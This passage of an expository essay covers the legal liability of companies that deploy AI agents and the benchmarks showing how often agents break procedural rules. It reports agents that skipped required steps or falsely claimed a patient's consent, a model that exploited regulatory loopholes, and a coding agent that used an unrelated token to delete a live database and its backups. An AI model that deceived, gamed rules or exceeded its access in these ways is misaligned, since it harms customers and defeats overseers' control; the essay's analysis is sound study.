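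A company that checks only final results can't tell whether its agent skipped a required step. Suppose a customer phones a bank to report an unauthorized payment. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a bank that requires written confirmation of the report must tell the customer so during the call and give the address where the customer should send it. An agent that skips this notice can still file the same dispute as one that gives it, and the bank's dispute records will look identical.

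*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and three other regulated fields. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but only 13.8% of all runs also met the process requirements. Four out of five runs that reached the right result therefore broke at least one requirement. The best model, GLM-5.1, passed both checks in only 21.7% of its runs.

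A regulator would probably object less often than that, because a single defect of any severity failed a run and some of the requirements came from the benchmark's own controls. Yu and colleagues also caution that failing their test is not a finding of legal noncompliance.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses software checks instead of an AI judge. It simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, and 14 models attempted each case three times. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). That share rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without a violation in only 52.5%.

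In one of these cases, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. The agent booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and falsely said that he had signed a consent covering the visit. Someone who looked only at the outcome would have seen only that he was on the way to getting his scooter.

Some agents reach the right answer without doing most of the required work. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran four models on procedures from SOP-Bench, including one for verifying business customers. On that procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs where the agent used fewer than half of the expected tools. A bank using such an agent might approve the right customers for months but be unable to prove that anyone had checked them.

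In an older and broader test, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) also counted failures such as not answering a customer's question.

| Study | Models | Work tested | Right results that involved a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Mistral-Large-3 | Airline and retail service | 27% to 78%, depending on model and field |
| Schabert and Peters, October 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Ministral 3 8B | Verifying business customers | 31% to 49%, depending on model |
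| Yu and colleagues, October 2026 | Seven, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 | Regulated customer service | 80% |
| Zhao and colleagues, October 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Payments | 22% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues, November 2026 | Fourteen, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 | Patient advocacy | 28% |

The percentages are not comparable because each team chose its own rules and its own definition of a violation. They also do not predict the violation rate of a particular company's agent. But they make it hard for a company to argue that good results alone prove its agent followed the procedure.

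### Why agents break rules they have read

Few of these failures happen because the agent doesn't know the rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built *Unfinished-Bench*, a set of 97 office scenarios in which the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The right response was to stop and report the problem. They tested 12 open models, putting the rule either in an internal document or in the user's instructions. In some runs they also told the agent to keep going until the work was finished, as the instructions for many commercial agents do.

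| Where the rule was | Violations without the push to finish | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents violated document rules under pressure to finish, their tools had already displayed the rule in 98.3% of cases. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. A log of such a violation is damaging evidence because it records that the agent had access to the rule and then broke it.

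The scenarios forced a conflict that most everyday tasks don't contain, so these rates are weak evidence of how often violations occur in ordinary work. The rates also varied by model, and with the push to finish, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of its runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

For a company with an approved template, the cheapest precaution is to put the required steps in the agent's task instructions, not only in a policy manual. It can also release the steps one at a time, giving the agent the next step only after it has reported on the current one. When Schabert and Peters did this, the share of all runs in which the agent answered correctly without doing the required work fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%.

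That improvement depends partly on a lenient measure, which counted a run as following the procedure if the agent used at least half the expected tools. When the researchers required every expected tool, adherence fell slightly for two of the four models. Releasing steps one at a time also cost two to three times as much and reduced accuracy on some procedures with many branches, where the agent needed to look ahead.

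### Whether agents write good procedures

Schabert and Peters warn that enforcing a poorly specified procedure produces "consistent but wrong execution." In a pilot run, one customer-service procedure had the agent consider escalating a case before considering whether it was already resolved, so agents escalated cases they should have closed. An AI system with access to the step-by-step records found the problem and reordered the steps in under a minute. Agents can therefore help repair procedures, at least when they have good records of what went wrong.

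Vasudevan and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how well agents plan from scratch. They gave two models a verified list of steps for each patient's case that would achieve the outcomes without breaking a rule. The share of fully compliant runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could usually carry out a sound plan but often failed to find one. This is a concern for any company that relies on runtime procedures, because the agent has to devise the plan itself, which it does less well than following one.

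However, software rather than a human expert found each route, and it had full knowledge of the simulated case, including facts that the agent had to discover by asking. A human advocate writing a plan on the first day wouldn't know those facts either, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much an expert's plan would add.

Drafts can also fail by being vague. Nandi and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft the procedures for their benchmark and had human experts check and correct them. In one example, the model had no description of the clinic's data and wrote a step to calculate a patient's smoking risk "using preferred methodology." Once it had the description, it listed the three categories to use: never, former and current. A clinic could not test whether staff had followed the first version, because it didn't name a method. The example doesn't show how often this problem occurs.

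A company can measure the quality of its own agent's procedures by comparing them with procedures written by its employees. It might take 100 past accounts and have both the agent and an experienced employee write a procedure for each. It would then put all 200 into the same format and have reviewers check them against a list of legally required steps, without knowing who wrote which. If the reviewers found a missing step in 4 of the employee's procedures and 15 of the agent's, the company would know that the agent had omitted required steps more often, which an adherence score would not show. The company should also carry out both sets in a test system, since a procedure can contain every required step and still fail because a database lacks the information it needs.

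### Procedures that obey the letter of a rule

An agent can satisfy a checklist of required steps while defeating its purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied this by training a model in 72 simulated settings governed by written rules. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Thirty-two of the settings reconstructed real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or regulators closed a known loophole. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but the strategies it developed matched, on average, 61% of the loopholes that authorities later closed.

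Training was only part of the cause, since the same model without further training found about 54% when the researchers sampled many answers. The settings were also simulations in which the model could see how its strategies would be scored. An AI judge decided which strategies matched a real loophole, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 examples.

The risk is greatest for a company that trains or adjusts its agent to score well on its own compliance tests. Suppose the retailer's template requires the agent to ask every buyer whether an item is faulty, and the retailer rewards the agent for keeping refunds low. The agent might word the question so that few buyers understand it. Every plan would contain the required step, and almost nobody would report a fault. The retailer could detect this by sending the agent 50 simulated buyers with faulty heaters and counting how many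 get their money back. It should keep such tests out of the agent's training, or the agent may learn to pass those too.

### How many procedures to test

No company can test every procedure thoroughly, so it has to draw conclusions from a sample. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 runtime procedures a month, and the company tests 300 chosen at random and finds no bad ones. If 1% of the procedures were bad, each test would have a 99% chance of passing, and the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The chance would be even lower if more than 1% were bad. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

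In general, the upper bound *p* after *n* tests without a failure is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 divided by *n*:

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad procedures still possible among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |

With a clean sample of 300, the company therefore can't rule out about 100 bad procedures every month, though there may be none. Finding one bad procedure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Whether these figures are acceptable depends on the harm, because 100 badly worded emails matter much less than 100 wrong doses. The 95% confidence level is a statistical convention and differs from the civil standard of proof, which is "more likely than not."

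The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which requires many different procedures. If the company runs the agent ten times on each of 30 accounts, it has 300 results but may have learned little more than it would from 30 tests. If the agent always repeats its result on the same account, the upper bound is about 10%, which allows nearly 1,000 bad procedures a month.

Agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues found 256 pairings of a model and a case in which the model acted without a necessary permission in at least one of three runs. In 68% of these pairings, it did so more than once. In all 16 runs of the scooter case that achieved the outcomes, the consent form contained the same false statement.

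Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61.3% of its runs on the payments tasks, but in all three attempts on only 40.0% of the tasks. Both figures would have been 61.3% if it had gotten the same result on every attempt at a given task. Passing once on an account therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will pass the next time.

A random sample can also include too few procedures for a rare but dangerous type of work. If 200 of the 10,000 procedures involve disputed debts, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six pass, the failure rate for disputed debts could still be almost 40%. The company should therefore sample disputed debts separately, and could review all 200 in 20 hours, at six minutes each.

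The calculation also assumes that the test detects every bad procedure. An expert reviewed 120 of the runs in CXBench, and the AI judge had missed about one in ten of the runs the expert considered defective. If the misses were random, the upper bound after 300 clean tests would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%. But if the judge always missed the same defect, such as a missing disclosure, more tests would not reveal it. The company should therefore first test the judge on known defects.

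If the company finds a defect and corrects its template, it needs new accounts for the next test. Otherwise it may only show that it has fixed the 300 accounts it already knew about. Schabert and Peters acknowledge this limitation in their own study, where they corrected some procedures using tasks that also appeared in the final evaluation.

### Retesting after the model changes

A test result applies only to the system the company tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the new one may write different procedures from the same template, so 300 tests of the old model without a failure no longer put a bound on the new model's failure rate.

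Different models also fail in different ways. Cao and colleagues examined 131 airline-service runs that had reached the right result improperly. GPT-5's errors were most often actions that the airline's policy didn't allow. Kimi-K2-Thinking more often misstated the policy, and Mistral-Large-3 more often misreported data such as prices. A company that built its safeguards around Mistral's errors would be poorly prepared for GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 made fewer errors overall.

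A newer model isn't always better at a given procedure. According to Schabert and Peters, Claude 4 Opus scored 72.4% in later SOP-Bench results, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3% with the same agent design. Sonnet is a smaller model than Opus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, but a company that switched from Opus to Sonnet would still have got worse results.

Smaller changes can matter as much. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and a company might lower it to save money. When Vasudevan and colleagues lowered it for Muse Spark 1.2, the share of runs that achieved the outcomes fell by 8.5 percentage points, but the share that did so without a violation fell by 27 points, from 44.0% to 17.0%. Customers might notice little difference, even though fewer than half as many runs achieved the outcomes without a violation. Instructions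 matter too, as shown by the effect of telling agents to finish the job.

A company should therefore retest whenever it changes the model, its settings, the instructions, the template or the tools. Where possible, it should choose a fixed version of the model, so that the vendor can't replace it without notice, and keep using the old version until the new one has passed. Reviewing 300 procedures at six minutes each takes 30 hours, which is feasible several times a year. Because the log records the model version, the company can then match each disputed procedure to the tests that covered it. If the vendor changed the model on June 10 and the company retested on July 1, it has no valid test result for the procedures the agent wrote between those dates.

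## Answering a negligence or board-oversight claim

Tests and logs also help a company accused of negligence, but in a negligence case the claimant has to prove a breach of duty, meaning that the company fell below the standard of care. Neither side wins on breach just by proving that a procedure existed.

Suppose a company manages apartment buildings and has an agent that plans repairs and controls the heating. In January, the agent finds a faulty valve in an empty apartment. It writes a plan to turn off the heating, order a new valve, and turn the heating back on when the part arrives in four days. It doesn't check the weather forecast. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $20,000 of damage to the apartment below. The neighbor sues, and the company answers that the agent followed its own plan exactly.

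### Custom, regulations and a company's own rules

The company might add that other property managers don't check the forecast either. Courts treat such a custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof of it. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver to pick up the weather bureau's twice-daily forecasts. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the tugs liable anyway. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to prudence, but a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

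Complying with a regulation or a technical standard has a similar effect. Obeying a safety statute usually doesn't disprove a breach of duty, even though breaking one can establish a breach by itself. In *Operational Agency*, a proposal for tracing fault through AI systems, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that a developer's documented adherence to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US government standard, could be powerful evidence of care. They acknowledge that a court could still find the whole industry too lax.

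A company's own rules can't set the standard of care either. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart, and her lawyer relied heavily on the store's manual for dealing with spills. The jury awarded her $420,000. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors that the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. A store may adopt strict rules for other reasons, such as looking tidy, and its own opinion of what is reasonable is irrelevant. The court added that, for the same reason, a company's sincere belief that it is careful is no defense if its conduct falls short.

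In *Meyers v. Rieck* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that breaking a nursing home's standing order was not malpractice by itself, though jurors could hear about the order as evidence. The order told staff to call a doctor immediately if a patient vomited more than once in 24 hours. A nurse waited at least 20 minutes after the second episode before trying to call, and the patient died. The court reasoned that if internal orders set the legal standard, organizations could choose the standard by which courts judge them. It wrote that it would hesitate to excuse a nurse who obeyed "such a slack order" if the order had told nurses to wait a day.

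This reasoning defeats the property manager's main argument. The agent's plan is a lenient rule the company set for itself, so following it exactly proves very little. The company has to defend the plan's content or show that it took reasonable care over how the agent wrote it.

### Whether breaking a runtime procedure counts against the deployer

Now suppose the agent's plan did include a forecast check, and the agent skipped it. If an employee had skipped the same step in a manual, the neighbor could use the lapse as evidence in most states, though some courts give it little or no weight. *Policies Alone Fall Short* (Burns, 2023) describes a Florida appeal that a tire shop won even though its employees had allegedly broken its policies by putting tires more than ten years old back on a car. JD Supra reports that in *Fulgham* the Texas Supreme Court held that a company's policies were not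 evidence of the standard of care.

Courts have not settled how to treat an agent's failure to follow a procedure it wrote at runtime. When a company doesn't follow its own manual, the manual helps a claimant by suggesting that the company knew about the risk and considered the precaution practical. An agent's plan is good evidence that the precaution was practical, since the agent could have checked the forecast in a second. It is weaker evidence of what the company knew, because no person had read it. Agents may also write very cautious plans, and skipping two of thirty steps may not be careless if the other 28 were enough.

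Courts also hesitate to penalize companies for breaking their own rules because doing so could discourage companies from writing demanding ones. An agent won't write worse plans out of fear of a lawsuit, but its deployer could tell it to write vaguer ones. A sensible court would therefore admit a violated plan as evidence but give it less weight than a violated template, which a person adopted with a particular risk in mind. A company that argues its runtime plans are too informal to count against it will have trouble presenting such plans as proof of care.

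### Whether there can be a custom if every plan differs

If an agent writes a different plan for every repair, no other company has used the disputed plan. Nobody can prove that following it is customary, so the parties have to argue about its content. The neighbor's lawyer might compare it with what the company's own employees did before the agent took over. If the employees had always drained the pipes before turning off the heating in winter, the company would have to explain why the agent did not.

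Companies can still have a custom for controlling their agents, even if the individual plans vary. Suppose most property managers prevent agents from turning off heating in freezing weather without a person's approval. The neighbor could use that practice as evidence. A claimant could also use the practice of a few careful deployers to argue that a control was necessary before most of the industry adopted it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand found "no custom at all" on radios, because some tugs had them and others did not, and concluded that those who thought them necessary were right. The suggestions from FINRA and Singapore's IMDA on logs and checkpoints don't bind a property manager, but they help a claimant prove that these precautions were known and available.

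Practices will keep changing while a case waits for trial. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, points out that courts often decide these cases years after the conduct but have to judge it by what was reasonable at the time. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns, according to the business news site PYMNTS, that reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards become established. A company can protect itself by keeping a dated record of which controls it considered, why it chose the ones it did, and what similar companies were doing.

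### Professionals and accepted practice

Accepted practice protects professionals more than other defendants. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the doctor's practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may reject such a practice if the experts' support for it has no logical basis. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court stopped using the *Bolam* test to decide which risks a doctor must tell a patient about.

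American courts generally judge professionals against their peers. *Meyers* requires nurses to have and use the skill and care ordinary among practitioners in similar places. But judges occasionally override a profession's customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, even though the profession did not routinely test people that young.

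A doctor whose agent writes a treatment plan for a single patient can't prove that other doctors use the same plan, but an expert can testify that its steps match accepted treatment for the condition. The doctor also has to defend the decision to rely on the agent. A doctor who followed the plan without reading it can't cite accepted practice for that decision if responsible doctors would have read it first. The claimant must still prove that the failure to read the plan caused the injury.

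Even a formal rule that protects doctors who follow approved guidelines may change few results. In *Greatest Impact Of Safe Harbor Rule May Be To Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid By Physicians*, Kachalia, Little and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009 and estimated that such a rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only 1% of them. They thought guidelines would do more good by preventing injuries. The study covered one state, and the reviewers had to judge from old files how a rule that didn't exist would have affected each case. Doctors and patients might also have behaved differently under such a rule. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that an approved template will win cases they would otherwise lose.

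### The argument that the agent acted on its own

The best-known decision rejecting a company's attempt to blame its AI agent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt claimed the difference in fare.

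Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it as "a remarkable submission". Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which required the customer, Moffatt, to prove a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

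A correct written policy therefore did not protect Air Canada when its software told a customer something else. A company with a good manual has the same problem if its agent ignores it. But *Moffatt* is a weak guide to how much care is enough. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not argue that it had tested or monitored it, so Rivers had no such evidence to weigh.

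Newer decisions also decline to treat an AI system as an independent wrongdoer, though they concern other areas of law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a misleading advertising case against a German medical practice whose chatbot allegedly called its two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and prohibited the false claims, but allowed a further appeal. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that another German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defense that users could check the answers themselves.

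DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their websites tell customers, even if the companies were careful. *Moffatt* doesn't go that far, because Rivers expressly found that the company was careless. A company with evidence that it tested its chatbot thoroughly could still ask a court for a different result.

On August 4, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which Amazon sought to stop Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on its site for customers. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under two computer-access laws because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the holding depended on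 the facts before the court. The case did not involve negligence, but it is discouraging for a business that deploys an agent. The decision helped the agent's developer by attributing the agent's actions to the user, and the deploying business may well be the user.

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, also restricts the argument. According to DLA Piper, it prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself on the ground that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The company may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. In California, the property manager could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted the freeze, but not that the agent was responsible instead of the company.

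Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say US law may not cover agents that go rogue. Their doubt makes more sense for claims that require intent, which an agent can't supply, than for claims that a company was careless in using the agent.

### Whether the deployer or the developer was careless

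An AI agent can't be negligent in law because it is not a person and owes no duties, so a claimant has to find a careless decision by a company or a person. For the deployer, that usually means choosing an unsuitable agent, giving it too much power, or failing to supervise it. For the developer, it could mean poor design, inadequate testing, or failing to warn customers about known weaknesses.

An incident from April 2026 shows that many such decisions can contribute to one loss. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent had a credential problem in a test environment, it improvised by using an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. According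 to *Nine Seconds*, a commentary by the law firm Wilk Auslander, the agent also deleted all the backups, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

A rental business that sued over lost bookings could blame PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it and for lacking a backup that was safe from that token. PocketOS could reply that the agent's developers should have designed it not to use credentials that nobody gave it for the task. Both arguments could be right, and courts in many places can divide the damages between PocketOS and the developers.

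Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility lies mostly with whoever accepts and uses what another party supplies. The model supplies text, the agent's software determines whether that text leads to action, the agent's owner is responsible for the agent, and the user is responsible for using the whole system. Burgess allows that negligent operating policies anywhere in the chain can shift the blame. This is a theory about cause and control, not a statement of the law, and it assumes that recipients can see and refuse what they receive. PocketOS could not refuse a deletion it learned about only afterwards, though it could have limited the token beforehand.

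Mukherjee and Chang would divide fault by examining the agent's goals, its ability to predict harm and its safeguards, and then asking who chose each. They worry that otherwise the companies will blame each other, with the user arguing that its instructions were harmless and the developer arguing that it only supplied a general-purpose tool. Courts have already let some claims against vendors go ahead. PYMNTS describes a discrimination case in which Workday, a maker of hiring software, could face direct liability because its screening tool allegedly acted as an agent of the employers using it.

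In the burst-pipe case, the property manager, as deployer, is a more natural defendant than the developer. It knew its buildings and their climate, gave the agent control of the heating, and could have blocked the agent from turning it off in freezing weather. The developer of a general-purpose agent knew none of this. The developer would have a weaker defense if it had advertised the agent as safe for unattended heating control, or if an update had removed a freeze warning without notice. A contract might let the property manager recover some of its costs from the developer, but it would not ordinarily defeat the neighbor's claim against the property manager.

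### Calculating whether review was worth its cost

Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The classic source is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), another case of a sunken barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, hit a tanker and sank. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

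*B* < *P* × *L*

The formula works best when *P* × *L* represents the loss that the precaution would avoid, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. Suppose a person takes six minutes to review one of the agent's repair plans, which costs $4 at $40 an hour. Review reduces the share of plans that cause a $20,000 loss from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000.

1. The expected loss without review is $20,000 ÷ 2,000 = $10 per plan.
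2. The expected loss with review is $20,000 ÷ 10,000 = $2 per plan.
3. Review therefore saves $8 per plan on average and costs $4, so skipping it looks negligent.

A company that writes 2,000 plans a day would spend $8,000 a day on review and prevent $16,000 of expected losses. If the reviewers approve plans without reading them and prevent only 30% of the losses, each review costs $4 and saves $3. This would not excuse the company, because it could have had better reviews for the same money.

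The result also depends on what other precautions the company has taken. Suppose that for 10 cents per plan, software can check the forecast and block dangerous shutoffs:

| Precaution | Cost per plan | Chance of a $20,000 loss | Expected loss per plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 2,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Human review | $4.00 | 1 in 10,000 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Automatic check | $0.10 | 1 in 5,000 | $4.00 | $4.10 |
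| Both | $4.10 | 1 in 12,500 | $1.60 | $5.70 |

Once the company has the automatic check, adding human review costs $4 and prevents only $2.40 of expected loss. On these figures, the company doesn't have to review every plan to avoid being negligent. But it could still be negligent if it doesn't review the riskiest ones, such as plans for old buildings in January, where the chance of a loss is much higher than average.

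The arithmetic is simple, but the probabilities are hard to establish. A company would need about 6,000 tests without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a loss is below 1 in 2,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000, by the same calculation that gave 1% after 300 clean tests. Hand introduced the algebra cautiously, and the court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away.

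A written calculation can also hurt the company that made it. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a California court relied on Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew the risks of a car's fuel system. A property manager should therefore count the neighbors' losses in full, not just what it expects to pay them, and should act on the result.

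### The agent's own risk estimates

The best evidence of *P* may come from the agent, since some agents record confidence scores or warnings as they work. Suppose the heating agent's log includes the line "3% chance of pipe damage if temperatures fall below freezing." The expected loss would be $600, while a review would cost $4. The log would also be evidence that the risk was foreseeable, which matters because a company can be negligent only about risks that a reasonable company would have foreseen.

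Mukherjee and Chang argue that courts should treat such records like a manufacturer's internal safety reports, which claimants have long used to prove that a company knew of a danger. They consider a developer that ignores its system's warnings to be in a weaker position than the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, who never received the warning. Most of their argument concerns developers, but it also applies to a deployer that receives the logs.

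An agent's risk estimate may be little more than a guess, for the same reasons that its stated reasoning is unreliable. And if an agent attaches a warning to every plan, the warnings don't help its deployer identify the dangerous ones. The company can compare past warnings with outcomes before a dispute arises. If 1,000 past plans carried a 3% warning and only one caused damage, the company has a good reason to give the warnings less weight. A company that never made the comparison will struggle to explain why it ignored them.

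Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer should be responsible for knowing about risks described in its model's training data. This goes too far if a court applies it broadly. A model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every known hazard, so almost any accident would count as foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts would have to work out the limits.

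A company might respond by telling its agent not to estimate risks. That would keep an embarrassing entry out of the log, but the company would also lose its chance to prevent the accident. A claimant could then argue that the company chose to operate without a cheap, available source of warnings, like the tugs without radios.

### How jurors judge people who follow or reject AI advice

In the United States, jurors often decide whether a defendant was careless, and there is some experimental evidence on how they treat AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment,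 participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting it. When it recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and providing standard treatment did not similarly protect the doctor.

Ignoring an AI system's warning seems to be legally riskier than missing a problem the system also missed. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the system had missed it too. When the researchers also told participants how often the system's warnings were false, the share siding with the patient in the flagged case fell to about 49%. In a similar case about lung cancer, this information made much less difference.

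These results suggest that a company should record its checker's rate of false alarms so that it can explain why a sensible reviewer overrode a particular warning. But participants in both experiments read short descriptions online, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The AI systems in the experiments also advised a doctor, whereas an agent may write a plan and carry it out before anyone can accept or reject it. Monroy, a litigation consultant, predicts in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors will treat even unexpected behavior by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

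### Directors' duty to oversee the company

A serious failure can also lead shareholders to sue the company's directors. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) established that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee compliance with the law. Shareholders usually bring such a claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They must show that the directors either made no real effort to set up a reporting system or had one and consciously ignored the information it produced.

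A board-oversight claim is much harder to win than a negligence claim. Shareholders must show bad faith, so directors who tried but did a poor job are not liable on this ground. However, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows that a company's procedures don't necessarily protect its board. Three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The company had safety procedures, and government inspectors visited its plants. But according to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was central to the company's business and the board had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

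Good templates and complete logs could fail to protect directors in the same way if nobody reports on them to the board. An agent that revises its procedures daily produces about 90 versions between quarterly meetings. Directors can't read them all, and the law doesn't expect them to, but they can ask for a regular report on how managers control the changes. For the collection agency that texted the wrong James Carter, the report might cover how many templates changed, who approved the changes, how many plans failed testing, how often employees overrode the agent, and what complaints arrived. Managers should also have to tell the board about some events immediately, such as 50 demands sent to the wrong people in one week.

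The figures should come from logs and tests, not from a summary the agent writes about itself. Directors also need to follow up on bad news. If a report shows that one plan in ten omits the identity check, and the minutes record no discussion of it, shareholders can argue that the board knowingly ignored a warning. The board's best evidence is often minutes showing that directors asked about the figure, set a deadline for a correction and checked the result at the next meeting.

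*Caremark* claims usually concern violations of law. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to prevent ordinary business losses, so repeated unlawful debt-collection texts fit the doctrine better than an accidentally deleted database. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility. A compliance chief who learns that an agent's procedures are failing may therefore have a personal duty to report it.

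### Strict liability, where care is no defense

Negligence law leaves some losses with the victim, because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. On the figures above, a property manager that used both precautions would still flood one apartment for every 12,500 plans, and the neighbors living there might recover nothing. Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a company can't defend itself by proving that it was careful.

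Manufacturers are already strictly liable for many defective products, but this rule has been difficult to apply to software in the United States because, as Mukherjee and Chang note, courts have often refused to classify software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability claim over a chatbot to proceed because the claim concerned the chatbot's design and not just its words. Procedure remains partly relevant even in product-liability cases, because US courts often judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

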